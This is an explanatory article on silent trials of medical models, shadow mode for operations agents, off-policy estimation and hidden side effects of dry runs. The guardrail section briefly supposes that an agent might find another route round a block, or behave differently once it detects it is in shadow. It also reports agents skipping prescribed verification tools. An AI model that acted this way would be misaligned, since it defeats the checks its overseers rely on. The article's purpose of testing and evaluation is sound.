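In medicine, a shadow run is usually called a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "shadow trial" among its other names. The definition in *STEP* (2026), which presents software for silent trials in pathology, also requires that the AI system stay unchanged throughout the trial and that its predictions be hidden from clinicians.

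*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a useful example from a children's hospital in Toronto. Some infants have a swollen kidney because urine doesn't drain properly. Most cases resolve without treatment, but others need surgery, and finding out which can take years of ultrasound scans and some painful tests. The researchers had trained a model to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery.

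On a random fifth of the original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of scoring a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one. The team considered misses especially harmful, so it had set the threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys in its validation data. At this threshold, the model caught 92% of the obstructed kidneys in the test and correctly cleared 69% of the others.

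From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients, while doctors treated those patients without seeing the predictions. The trial covered 523 kidneys, 136 of them obstructed. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model classified every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

The AUROC fell mainly because the image format had changed. The original images were JPEG files, which compress an image by discarding some detail, while the new ones were PNG files, which keep all of it. Kwong and colleagues first suspected differences between the patients, because the infants in the silent trial were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. When the team saved the new images as JPEG files before giving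 them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

This fixed the model's ranking but not its threshold, which was now too low. The model caught 98% of the obstructed kidneys, more than the team's target of 90%, but cleared only 32% of the others. The team retrained it on the old and new data and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidneys. The AUROC was 0.91, and the model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys and cleared 54% of the others. A higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms but might have missed a few more obstructed kidneys.

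A test on stored data would have missed the fault, because the stored images came from the same source as the training images. Without the silent trial, the hospital's doctors would presumably have noticed soon that the model always gave the same answer. A fault that affected one scanner in ten would have been much harder to notice.

Language models can lose accuracy in the same way. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for six side effects of immunotherapy in notes about cancer patients. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported side effects that are real with the share of real side effects that the system reports, and has a maximum of 1. On 263 stored notes, the system scored 0.92 for current side effects. It then ran silently for three months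 in 2025 on 884 new notes, and scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

Some of this drop comes from a change in what the researchers counted. The 0.92 score covers only whether a side effect was present, but the later scores also include its severity, its cause and how certain the doctor was. The researchers attribute the decline to changes in the patient mix and in how doctors write notes. The system agreed fully with human reviewers on severity in 62% of the silent notes and on cause in 87%.

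In their review, El Arab and colleagues also found that good results on past data frequently didn't last when studies tested models on new patients or in other hospitals. But the review includes the kidney study, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

Silent trials have no common standard. *STEP* cites a review that identified 75 of them in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes what appears to be the same review, led by the university's researchers. They found no formal guidelines and wide variation in how hospitals ran the trials and measured success. Some trials reported measures of no use to clinicians, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. A hospital told that a model passed a silent trial should therefore ask what the trial measured.

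### Working beside human operators

An AI agent that handles server failures investigates problems and chooses a series of actions, so its operators need to calibrate more than one score. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of such agents, recommends increasing their authority in stages. The agent first works on past failures, and its operators compare its evidence, costs and timing with those of the people who handled those failures. It then investigates live alerts in a read-only shadow mode, while only people may make changes. The survey also advises keeping passwords and general command lines out of the agent's reach, which makes the shadow run enforced rather than asserted.

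The survey ties each increase in authority to what the agent has already done, not to how capable its model is. By this rule, an agent that has correctly diagnosed 500 failures has earned some trust in its diagnoses, but it has no record yet of restarting servers. The survey also recommends returning an agent to shadow mode if it starts taking more unsupported actions or if the monitoring data it relies on changes. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* similarly suggests that laboratories follow the silent period with a pilot that has limited privileges and requires human approval. The laboratory should consider testing the system again if the model, the prompt or the permissions change.

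*The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes a 90-day plan for a company's first agent and calls shadow mode the plan's "most important discipline". It predicts that a shadow run will uncover problems such as missing data, unnecessary escalations and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. For example, an employee may have spent years fixing wrong customer numbers before entering orders. If nobody told the people who built the agent, it would enter the wrong numbers.

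Comparing only the final decisions can make an agent look safer than it is. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested agents on procedures like those that banks use to verify customers. The agents reached between 31% and 49% of their correct answers without using any of the prescribed verification tools. If most applicants are honest, an agent that approves them without checking their documents will nearly always agree with a careful employee, but it will miss a forged passport. The comparison should therefore cover the agent's tool calls as well as its answers. The paper's remedy is to split the procedure into fixed steps and have the agent record the inputs and outputs of each one, which limits the agent's freedom but produces a record that others can check.

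When the agent and the human operator disagree, the operator may be the one who is wrong, as with GitHub's old merge code. The person judging the disagreements should preferably not know which answer came from the agent. Some of the agreements may also be mistakes that both made.

A guardrail, a program that blocks an agent's forbidden actions, can run in shadow too. Its operators can count how many ordinary actions it would have blocked and adjust its threshold before it blocks anything. But as with SELinux's permissive mode, none of the agent's actions are blocked during the trial. Once the guardrail is live, the agent might give up after the first block or look for another way to do the same thing. An agent that detects it is in shadow may also behave differently from the start.

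### What would have happened otherwise

Shadow data record what the candidate would have chosen, but not what would have happened as a result. This hardly matters in the infant kidney example, because a hidden prediction doesn't affect the kidney and the true answer emerges later. It matters more for the bank, because customers will report fraud only in payments the live model allows. When the live model blocks a payment, the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent, and then it can't tell whether a candidate would have been right to allow it. The 200 known frauds in the threshold example may therefore leave out many of the most obvious ones, because the live model blocked them.

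The problem is worst when an action is meant to change what someone does. Suppose that when customers try to cancel their subscriptions, a company's live system offers them a discount with probability 1/4 and otherwise offers nothing. A candidate system running in shadow would offer the discount with probability 3/4. The company wants to know how many customers would stay if the candidate replaced the live system, but it has seen only how they responded to the live system's choices.

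The inverse-propensity estimate answers this by giving more weight to the cases in which the live system did something that the candidate would do more often. For case i, let xᵢ be what the system knew about the customer, aᵢ the action that the live system took, and rᵢ the reward, which is 1 if the customer stayed and 0 otherwise. Let live(a | x) and cand(a | x) be the probabilities that the live system and the candidate choose action a for that customer. With n cases, the estimate is

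V = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × cand(aᵢ | xᵢ) / live(aᵢ | xᵢ).

Here are four customers:

| Customer | Live system offered | Ratio of candidate to live probability | Reward | Reward × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Discount | (3/4) / (1/4) = 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | Nothing | (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Carla | Nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| David | Nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3⅓, and dividing by four gives 0.83. Half of the customers stayed under the live system, and an estimated 83% would have stayed under the candidate. Anna counts three times because the candidate would make her kind of offer three times as often.

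Four cases are far too few. If Anna had left, the estimate would have been 0.08. With thousands of customers, these chance differences shrink, but only slowly if the ratios are large.

The method works because, for a given kind of customer x, the live system takes action a with probability live(a | x), and the formula divides the reward by that same probability. The two probabilities cancel, leaving each action's average reward weighted by how often the candidate would choose it. They cancel only if the live system takes the action at least sometimes.

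Suppose the live system never offers a discount. No customer in the data has received one, so the formula never divides by zero and no error reveals the problem. The live system withholds the discount with probability 1 and the candidate with probability 1/4, so the ratio for each of the four customers is 1/4. If two of the four stay, the estimate is (1/4 + 1/4) / 4, or 0.125. This estimate counts every discount as a failure because the data contain no evidence about discounts, so the company would conclude that the candidate would drive away nearly all of its customers. Analysts can catch this by checking the average of the ratios, which should be about 1 but is 1/4 here.

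Many live systems have this defect because they follow fixed rules. If a fraud model blocks every payment above a threshold, there is no data on what happens when such a payment goes through, and collecting more shadow data doesn't help. The bank could let a random 1% of those payments through and count each of them 100 times, but it would then be changing real decisions and losing real money, which would violate the shadow run's guarantee of no side effects.

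The estimate also needs the live system's true probabilities. Software can record them, but a human operator can't say that she had a 30% chance of restarting a server. Analysts can estimate such probabilities from past decisions, but the result may be wrong if the operator relied on something missing from the data, such as a colleague's phone call. For an agent that takes several steps, the ratios multiply. If the candidate is twice as likely as the live system to take each of ten steps, that case gets a weight of 1,024.

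*AI as an intervention* recommends using both silent trials and off-policy evaluation, the family of methods that includes this estimate, before an expensive randomised trial. Neither can replace the trial. As *TRIAGE* points out, a silent run can detect drift in a model's calibration, but only a study in which people see the outputs can measure how those outputs change their decisions.

Gallifant and colleagues later did such a study, although it didn't involve patient care. Seventeen research staff reviewed notes, some with the system's help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four. The staff also agreed with each other much more, but the accuracy of their severity grades did not clearly change. Some of that agreement may have come from following the same suggestions, including wrong ones, which a silent run could not have revealed.

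### When staff see the silent output

As with the list of names in the homelessness trial, predictions that reach someone who can act on them spoil the measurement, and this can lead engineers to damage a good model. Suppose a hospital tests a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, and the model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk. A researcher mentions the list to a doctor, who treats these patients early, and only 30 of them deteriorate instead of 60. In the trial's data, the model now seems to overstate the risk by a factor of two. If the engineers halve its probabilities to correct for this, and the hospital later sets the threshold at 50%, the model will no longer flag patients like these, who benefit from early treatment.

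El Arab and colleagues describe a study of the same effect in models already in use. Successful models appeared to get worse because staff acted on their warnings. Monitoring that accounted for this could avoid harmful retraining.

A leak can also make a model look better than it is. In the kidney trial, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. A surgeon who had seen a high score might have operated in a doubtful case, and the prediction would then have counted as correct. So it mattered that the doctors in Toronto didn't see the predictions.

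The simplest protection is to store the predictions where clinicians can't open them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent run of this kind over six months and 1,052 admissions. The model predicted each child's length of stay on arrival, and the researchers compared the stored predictions with actual outcomes. A log of everyone who opens the predictions also helps, because analysts can then examine the affected cases separately.

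If a prediction suggests that a patient is in immediate danger, and the researcher has good reason to believe it, the researcher should speak up even if that compromises the data. The trial's protocol should specify who makes that decision and how to record it, so that the analysts know which patients' outcomes the model may have changed.

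## How does a dry run come to change things unnoticed, and how can that be caught?

A faulty dry run prints "no changes" even though it has changed something in a place the reader has no reason to check. It seldom leaves a record as clear as a hospital's log of access to its silent predictions, which shows who opened them.

### A flag that gets lost

Suppose a dental clinic has a script that moves a dentist's Thursday appointments to Friday and emails the patients. Because sending 40 emails takes a while, the script adds 40 jobs to a queue, and a second program, the worker, sends the queued emails once an hour. With --dry-run, the script changes the appointments inside a database transaction and rolls it back, but it still adds the jobs to the queue. Each job contains only a patient's address and new appointment time, with nothing to show that it came from a dry run. The worker therefore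 emails 40 patients that their appointments are on Friday, when they are still on Thursday.

A queued job runs later, in another program and often on another machine. The dry-run flag reaches it only if a programmer writes the flag into the job.

Even without a queue, passing the flag to every part of a program is a lot of work. Python's original tool for building and installing packages, distutils, had a --dry-run option, but each command had to implement it. One of its developers, eric.araujo (2010), was "amazed to see that the majority of commands don't even bother with dry-run". Ziadé (2010) confirmed in *install --dry-run broken?* that a dry run of an installation ended in an error, because the build step had correctly created no files and the next step had nothing to copy.

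Developers in the thread *install --dry-run broken?* considered replacing the flag with a sandbox that would fake every file operation. The sandbox would have covered all commands without changes to each one, but it would have faked only operations that went through Python's own functions. External programs such as compilers would have had to be handled separately.

distutils' successor eventually gave up on the option. Setuptools removed it in February 2026, because the feature "by its nature threads through lots of core and ancillary functionality". That is a loss for users, but a missing option is safer than one that some commands ignore.

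### A flag that the receiver ignores

In *--dry-run option doesn't work* (Fulton, 2010), a user reported that distutils' install command ignored --dry-run, and that placing the option before the command's name led to an error. The error was the better outcome, because the user could see that something was wrong. A later report, *pysetup installed distribute despite dry run option being specified* (Araujo, 2013), is not a confirmed case, because the developers closed it as out of date while it was still waiting for a test.

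Web services that ignore unknown parameters usually do so to let old servers work with newer clients, but a server that ignores a request for a dry run carries out the operation for real. The fault can therefore appear without any change to the caller's program. Suppose a billing company introduces dry runs in version 8 of its service, and a customer tests them thoroughly. If the company then returns to version 7 because of an unrelated problem, the customer's next preview pays out money. Settings can also differ between servers. When Kubernetes' server-side dry run was new, administrators could switch it on or off, according to Kubernetes (2019).

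A service can avoid this by giving dry runs their own web address, such as /preview-refund, instead of a parameter. An older server that doesn't have the address returns an error. Requiring the server to confirm in its reply that the run was dry is a weaker remedy, because a missing confirmation prevents the other 199 refunds but not the first, which has already gone out.

### Previews that run code

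Some dry runs have to run code to find out what the real run would do.

GNU make builds software by running lists of commands, called recipes, from a file called a makefile. With the option -n, it normally prints the commands without running them. Large projects often have a makefile in each folder, and a recipe in the main one uses the variable `$(MAKE)` to start make again for each of the others. If -n stopped these commands too, the preview would omit most of the project. According to GNU, make therefore runs any recipe line that contains `$(MAKE)`, even with -n, and passes -n on to the second make.

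The exception covers the whole line, including anything else on it. Consider this recipe:

```
release:
	$(MAKE) package && ./upload.sh
```

Someone who types `make -n release` expects make only to list commands, but it can also run a line that calls a second make and then `upload.sh`. The second make receives `-n`, prints how it would build the package, and finishes successfully. The same line then runs `upload.sh`, which doesn't check for `-n` and uploads whatever package is left from the last build.

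A milder version of this led to a bug report in 2022. A recipe line started a second make and used `tee` to save its output to a log file. Another recipe was supposed to create the log folder first, but `-n` kept that recipe from running, so `tee` couldn't write the log. If the folder had existed from an earlier build, the preview would have overwritten the real build's log without an error.

Smith (2022), in *GNU Make bug report*, replied that this was not a bug and that make could not do better. People who write such makefiles have to allow for -n themselves. He showed how a recipe can detect -n and leave out the log file. He also suggested marking the recipe that creates the folders so that it runs even under -n. This would fix the error, but the dry run would then create the folders, which is another side effect.

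The manual section reproduced in manpagez's *Instead of Executing Recipes* describes one more exception. A makefile can include other makefiles, and recipes may generate some of these. Because make needs the complete instructions before it can list anything, it runs those recipes even under -n.

The same problem can arise when Terraform makes a plan. Its description of the infrastructure can refer to a data source, such as a list of existing networks. According to HashiCorp's *Query infrastructure data*, Terraform tries to query data sources during planning and can only read from them. But one type, the external data source, gets its data by running a program the user chooses. According to an older Terraform manual, this program is expected to have "no observable side-effects" and runs again whenever Terraform refreshes its information. That expectation does not prevent the program from making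 changes, such as creating a server.

Some users learn this by accident. In *Terraform data external resource bash script executing while run terraform plan*, a user asked how to keep a script from running during the plan and again during the real run. The forum closed the topic after 180 days without an answer.

Programmers who extend Terraform can make the same mistake when they write data sources. HashiCorp's *Data Sources* says these "are intended to have no side-effects". In *Data source side effects*, a developer asks for advice about a data source that behaved unexpectedly. He had designed it to store a setting in memory whenever Terraform read it, so that a later step could use the setting. This side effect was harmless to outsiders, but Terraform would have accepted a harmful one too.

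pip, which installs Python packages, has to find out which other packages each one needs before it can list what it would install. Many packages come as wheels, ready-made files that state their requirements. Others come as source code, and pip's own code notes that it has to generate the information for these. In the older method, which pip's *setup.py (legacy)* describes, pip runs a script called setup.py that the package's author wrote. It follows that `pip install --dry-run` can run a stranger's code on the user's machine before the user has decided to install anything. The user can avoid this by telling pip to accept only wheels.

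The dry run also downloads files. A user complained in *Pip install --dry-run shouln't download full wheels when metadata file available* that pip fetched an entire wheel when a small metadata file would have been enough. Another participant pointed out that pip keeps the wheel, which makes a later installation faster. A third had seen the word "Downloading", assumed that pip was actually installing the package, and interrupted it.

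### Keys and addresses that still work

A mistake in a dry run does damage only if the run can reach something real. It often can, because previewing real data requires access to it, and the simplest way to provide that access is to reuse the real run's password.

Terraform's external data source, for example, runs a program and passes it all of Terraform's environment variables, which are settings a program inherits from whatever started it. These often include the keys to a company's cloud account, so a script meant only to look up a network's name may be able to delete the network.

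This is particularly risky for teams that run `terraform plan` automatically on every proposed change. The plan is meant to help a reviewer decide whether the change is safe, but if the change adds an external data source, the plan can run that source's program with the team's keys before the reviewer has seen the change.

Live email addresses can cause the same trouble even without a password. Suppose the clinic's developers test the appointment script on a copy of the real database. The copy contains the patients' real email addresses, so any email the test sends by mistake goes to real patients. In the tests Anthropic ran with Irregular, the models likewise had a working internet connection that nobody had meant to provide.

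### Shared machines and shared patience

A run that changes no data can still use up resources that others need. On July 2, 2019, a shadow run of a single security rule took down much of Cloudflare's network for 27 minutes. Cloudflare filters and speeds up traffic for many websites, and its firewall compares each request with thousands of rules. The new rule was in "simulate" mode, which tests a rule on real traffic without blocking any of it. Cloudflare uses this mode to measure how often a rule would be right or wrong.

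Graham-Cumming (2019) explains in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that the problem was the rule's regular expression, a pattern for searching text. Part of the pattern looked for any text, then any text again, then an equals sign, then any text. There are many ways to divide a text between the first two, and the program tried them in turn. It needed 23 steps for the three characters `x=x`. With 20 x's after the equals sign, the text is about seven times as long, but the program needed 555 steps, or 24 times as many.

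The rule went live worldwide within seconds and tied up the processors that handled web traffic on every machine. Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic, and visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages. The first alarm came after three minutes. The engineers at first suspected an attack. Once they found the cause, they had trouble switching the firewall off because the login to their control panel ran through Cloudflare's network.

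Graham-Cumming lists 11 causes, including the accidental removal of a limit on processor use some weeks earlier and a procedure that let new rules go everywhere at once. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), an analysis on a blog about software failures, adds another, which is that the shadow run used the same machines as the live rules. Cloudflare restored the limit and planned to release rules in stages, which would make a repeat less likely or less severe. But a simulated rule can still slow down the live ones as long as they share processors.

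Other code meant only to observe can do similar harm. Surfing Complexity's *The Canva outage* (2024) mentions an OpenAI incident in which telemetry, the automatic collection of measurements, played a part, and a Netflix performance problem that involved locks in a tracing library.

A copied request can still add load to a shared system, even if the sender doesn't wait for the answer. When engineers at Wikimedia planned to copy some of their image traffic to a new server, they chose this "fire & forget" method to reduce the overhead of the second request. But if both servers fetch the original image from the same storage, the storage still has to serve it twice.

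People's attention is also a shared resource that a dry run can take up. Microsoft Entra controls who can sign in to a company's systems, and its report-only mode lets administrators try out a new sign-in policy without enforcing it. Microsoft warns that a policy requiring devices to meet the company's security rules may still prompt people on Macs, iPhones and Android devices to choose a certificate. The prompts may repeat until the device meets the rules.

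The reason is that Entra identifies these devices by a certificate that the user has to select, according to Microsoft's description of the enforced policy. Report-only mode doesn't prompt people for a second form of identification or for consent to terms of use, because it can record that it would have done so. But it can't check a device without identifying it.

Microsoft advises administrators to exclude the affected platforms from the trial. This spares the users of those platforms, but the trial then can't show how the policy would affect them. An administrator who tests a policy only on Windows computers may find no problems, then lock out everyone with a Mac when the policy is first enforced.

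### Why nobody looks

The Cloudflare failure was obvious, but a stray email or an extra refund is much harder to notice, and the message "no changes" gives people a reason not to check for one. That message usually comes from the same program that made the change, so a programmer who forgot about the email queue when writing the dry run will have left it out of the report too.

The person who runs the script is rarely the one who notices its effect. In the clinic, the receptionist sees the preview, but the emails go to the patients. A patient who finds the message odd may phone the clinic, where someone will look at the calendar, see the appointment still on Thursday, and assume the patient misread the email.

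The real run can then make the fault hard to notice. If the receptionist approves the preview and runs the script properly that afternoon, the appointments move to Friday, matching the emails that went out in the morning. The only sign of the fault is that each patient gets two emails. If the leaked effect is idempotent, like creating a folder, repeating it doesn't leave a duplicate.

If the dry run's account has the same password as the live system, the dry run's actions look like the live system's in every log.

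A problem with email can go unnoticed for days, as it did at Honeycomb, a company whose software alerts engineers to faults. One November 18, the company released a defective update to the telemetry it uses for business figures, and until November 22 it failed to send about 94% of the emails that should have warned customers of problems. Honeycomb found out when a customer complained. The update was not a dry run, and it stopped emails rather than sending unwanted ones, but it was meant only to improve measurements and nobody expected it to affect customers.

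People run previews more often and with less thought than real operations, so a small side effect of a preview may happen hundreds of times before anyone traces it.

### Comparing the world before and after

The most direct test is to record the state of everything the operation could affect before and after a dry run. The tester needs an independent observer, a program or person that doesn't rely on the tested program's report or code. An observer that uses the clinic's script to count the moved appointments will repeat the script's mistakes.

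A developer at the clinic could start with a copy of the database that contains three invented patients. She saves the contents to a file, runs the script with --dry-run at 9:15, and saves the contents again. The two files are identical. If she stopped there, she would conclude that the dry run works. Here is what she would find if she looked further:

| Where she looks | When | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
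| The script's message | 9:15 | "3 appointments would move. No changes saved." |
| The database | 9:16 | No difference |
| The mail server's log | 9:16 | No emails |
| The queue | 9:16 | Three new jobs |
| The mail server's log | 10:01 | Three emails |

Checking the mail server right after the run would also have missed the fault. She has to keep watching until the slowest job the run could have started has had time to finish. If the clinic also sends monthly statements, that may take weeks, so inspecting the queues directly is more practical.

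She should also run the script once without --dry-run, on the same copy and with the same observers. They should record three moved appointments and three emails. If they record no emails, they can't detect emails, so finding none during the dry run doesn't show that none were sent.

This comparison is harder on a live system because other people keep changing things. Testing on a copy avoids the problem. If that is impossible, the tester can compare the period of the dry run with a similar period without one, although a single extra email among thousands will not stand out. The tester also has to measure locks and processor use during the run.

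### Refusing every change

A comparison reveals only the effects that happened. To find out what a dry run attempts, the tester can repeat it with credentials that allow reading but not writing, and with outgoing network traffic blocked. Every refused attempt counts as a defect, even if it seems trivial. An email blocked during the test, for example, would have been sent on a machine without the firewall, which is where most people will run the script.

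The list of refusals should come from the firewall and the database. Many programs catch errors and carry on, so the refusals may not appear in the script's own output. The clinic's developer also has to block the worker's traffic, since the worker sends the emails. Blocking the script's access to the queue is better, because the refusal then comes immediately and points to the line of code at fault.

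A program may also stop at the first refusal and never reach the second mistake, so the tester has to repeat the run after each fix or let a recording proxy answer the calls so that the script continues.

For some dry runs, a refusal is the correct result. Dry runs in Kubernetes and EC2 check whether the caller has permission to make the real change, so a caller with read-only credentials should get an error. The clinic's script, however, changes the appointments and then rolls them back, so read-only access to the database would stop it at the first appointment. The developer can let the script keep its write access, block everything else, and rely on the comparison to catch changes to the database.

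A test that blocks outside connections needs a list of exceptions for legitimate reads. If a dry run has to fetch a price from an outside service, the tester can allow a connection to that service alone. The test can't catch changes made through an allowed connection, so a long list of exceptions is a warning sign.

Terraform passes its environment variables to the external programs it runs, so if the tester starts `terraform plan` with read-only keys in those variables, the programs inherit them. A program may still find keys with write access in a file on the machine, so the test should run on a machine that has no other keys.

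### Planting marker records

A marker record is an invented record with a value that appears nowhere else. The clinic could add a patient with an unused email address the developers own. Any message to that address after a dry run must have come from the script or something it started, whichever route it took. This works even if the developer doesn't know about the queue.

Markers are most useful in shadow runs, where comparing the whole system before and after doesn't work because the live system is supposed to change things. If the live billing service refunds a marker customer once, her account should show one refund. If it shows two, the candidate has also issued one.

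A marker has to look ordinary, because programs often skip addresses that are obviously for testing. A patient called "Test Test" may pass through the script without triggering an email that every real patient would get. Markers also can't be used to detect effects that don't involve a particular record, such as an exhausted quota.

Giving the dry run its own password serves a similar purpose. Any action that an outside service logs under that password came from the dry run, not the live system.

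### Testing every kind of operation

A dry run may work for one operation and fail for another. In distutils, it failed for most commands. eric.araujo marked the missing tests as an easy task for a beginner, but somebody still had to write them for each command.

Kubernetes' test plan covers every known type of object "to make sure that nothing is missing". Most objects go through the same storage code, but some types need more than storage, so testing one or two would not be enough. One of the test files in the plan is for services, which give programs a stable network address. Kubernetes takes these addresses from a limited pool, so a dry run that reserved one and never returned it would have a side effect even though it saved no object.

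The plan includes tests of the feature at several levels, such as the storage layer, the part that receives requests, and the command-line program. These tests can show where a flag gets lost, which a test of the whole system can't do by itself. The developers reported that the feature had been in beta for four releases without a serious bug.

Other projects can copy the principle with little work if the program keeps a list of its own operations. The test goes through that list, so if a programmer adds an operation and forgets its dry run, the test fails the next time it runs. If the test used a list typed by hand, it would pass, because the new operation would be missing until someone added it.

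External services need a different kind of test because they can change without notice. Before each important dry run, the caller can send one preview request that would be harmless if the service carried it out, such as a refund of one cent to the company's own account. If the cent arrives, the service has ignored the preview flag.

### What a passed test proves

If a dry run passes all these tests, the named observers saw no difference for the operations, inputs and versions tested, during the time they watched. This is useful evidence, because most of the faults described here would have shown up the first time anyone looked in the right place. But no number of clean runs can prove noninterference, because a single stray email in a later run would refute it.

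Cloudflare's rule had passed its tests, which sent a huge collection of requests through the firewall and checked that it blocked the right ones. The tests didn't measure processor use. Measuring it might not have been enough, because the old logs showed that the tests took no longer with the faulty rule. It seems that none of the test requests triggered the rule's heavy processor use.

The clinic could miss a side effect in the same way if its script sends a letter through a printing company when a patient has no email address. If all three invented patients have email addresses, every test passes. The first real preview that includes a patient without one will order a letter, unless the clinic has kept the test's firewall rule in place for everyday dry runs. With the rule in place, the order fails and the firewall logs the refusal.
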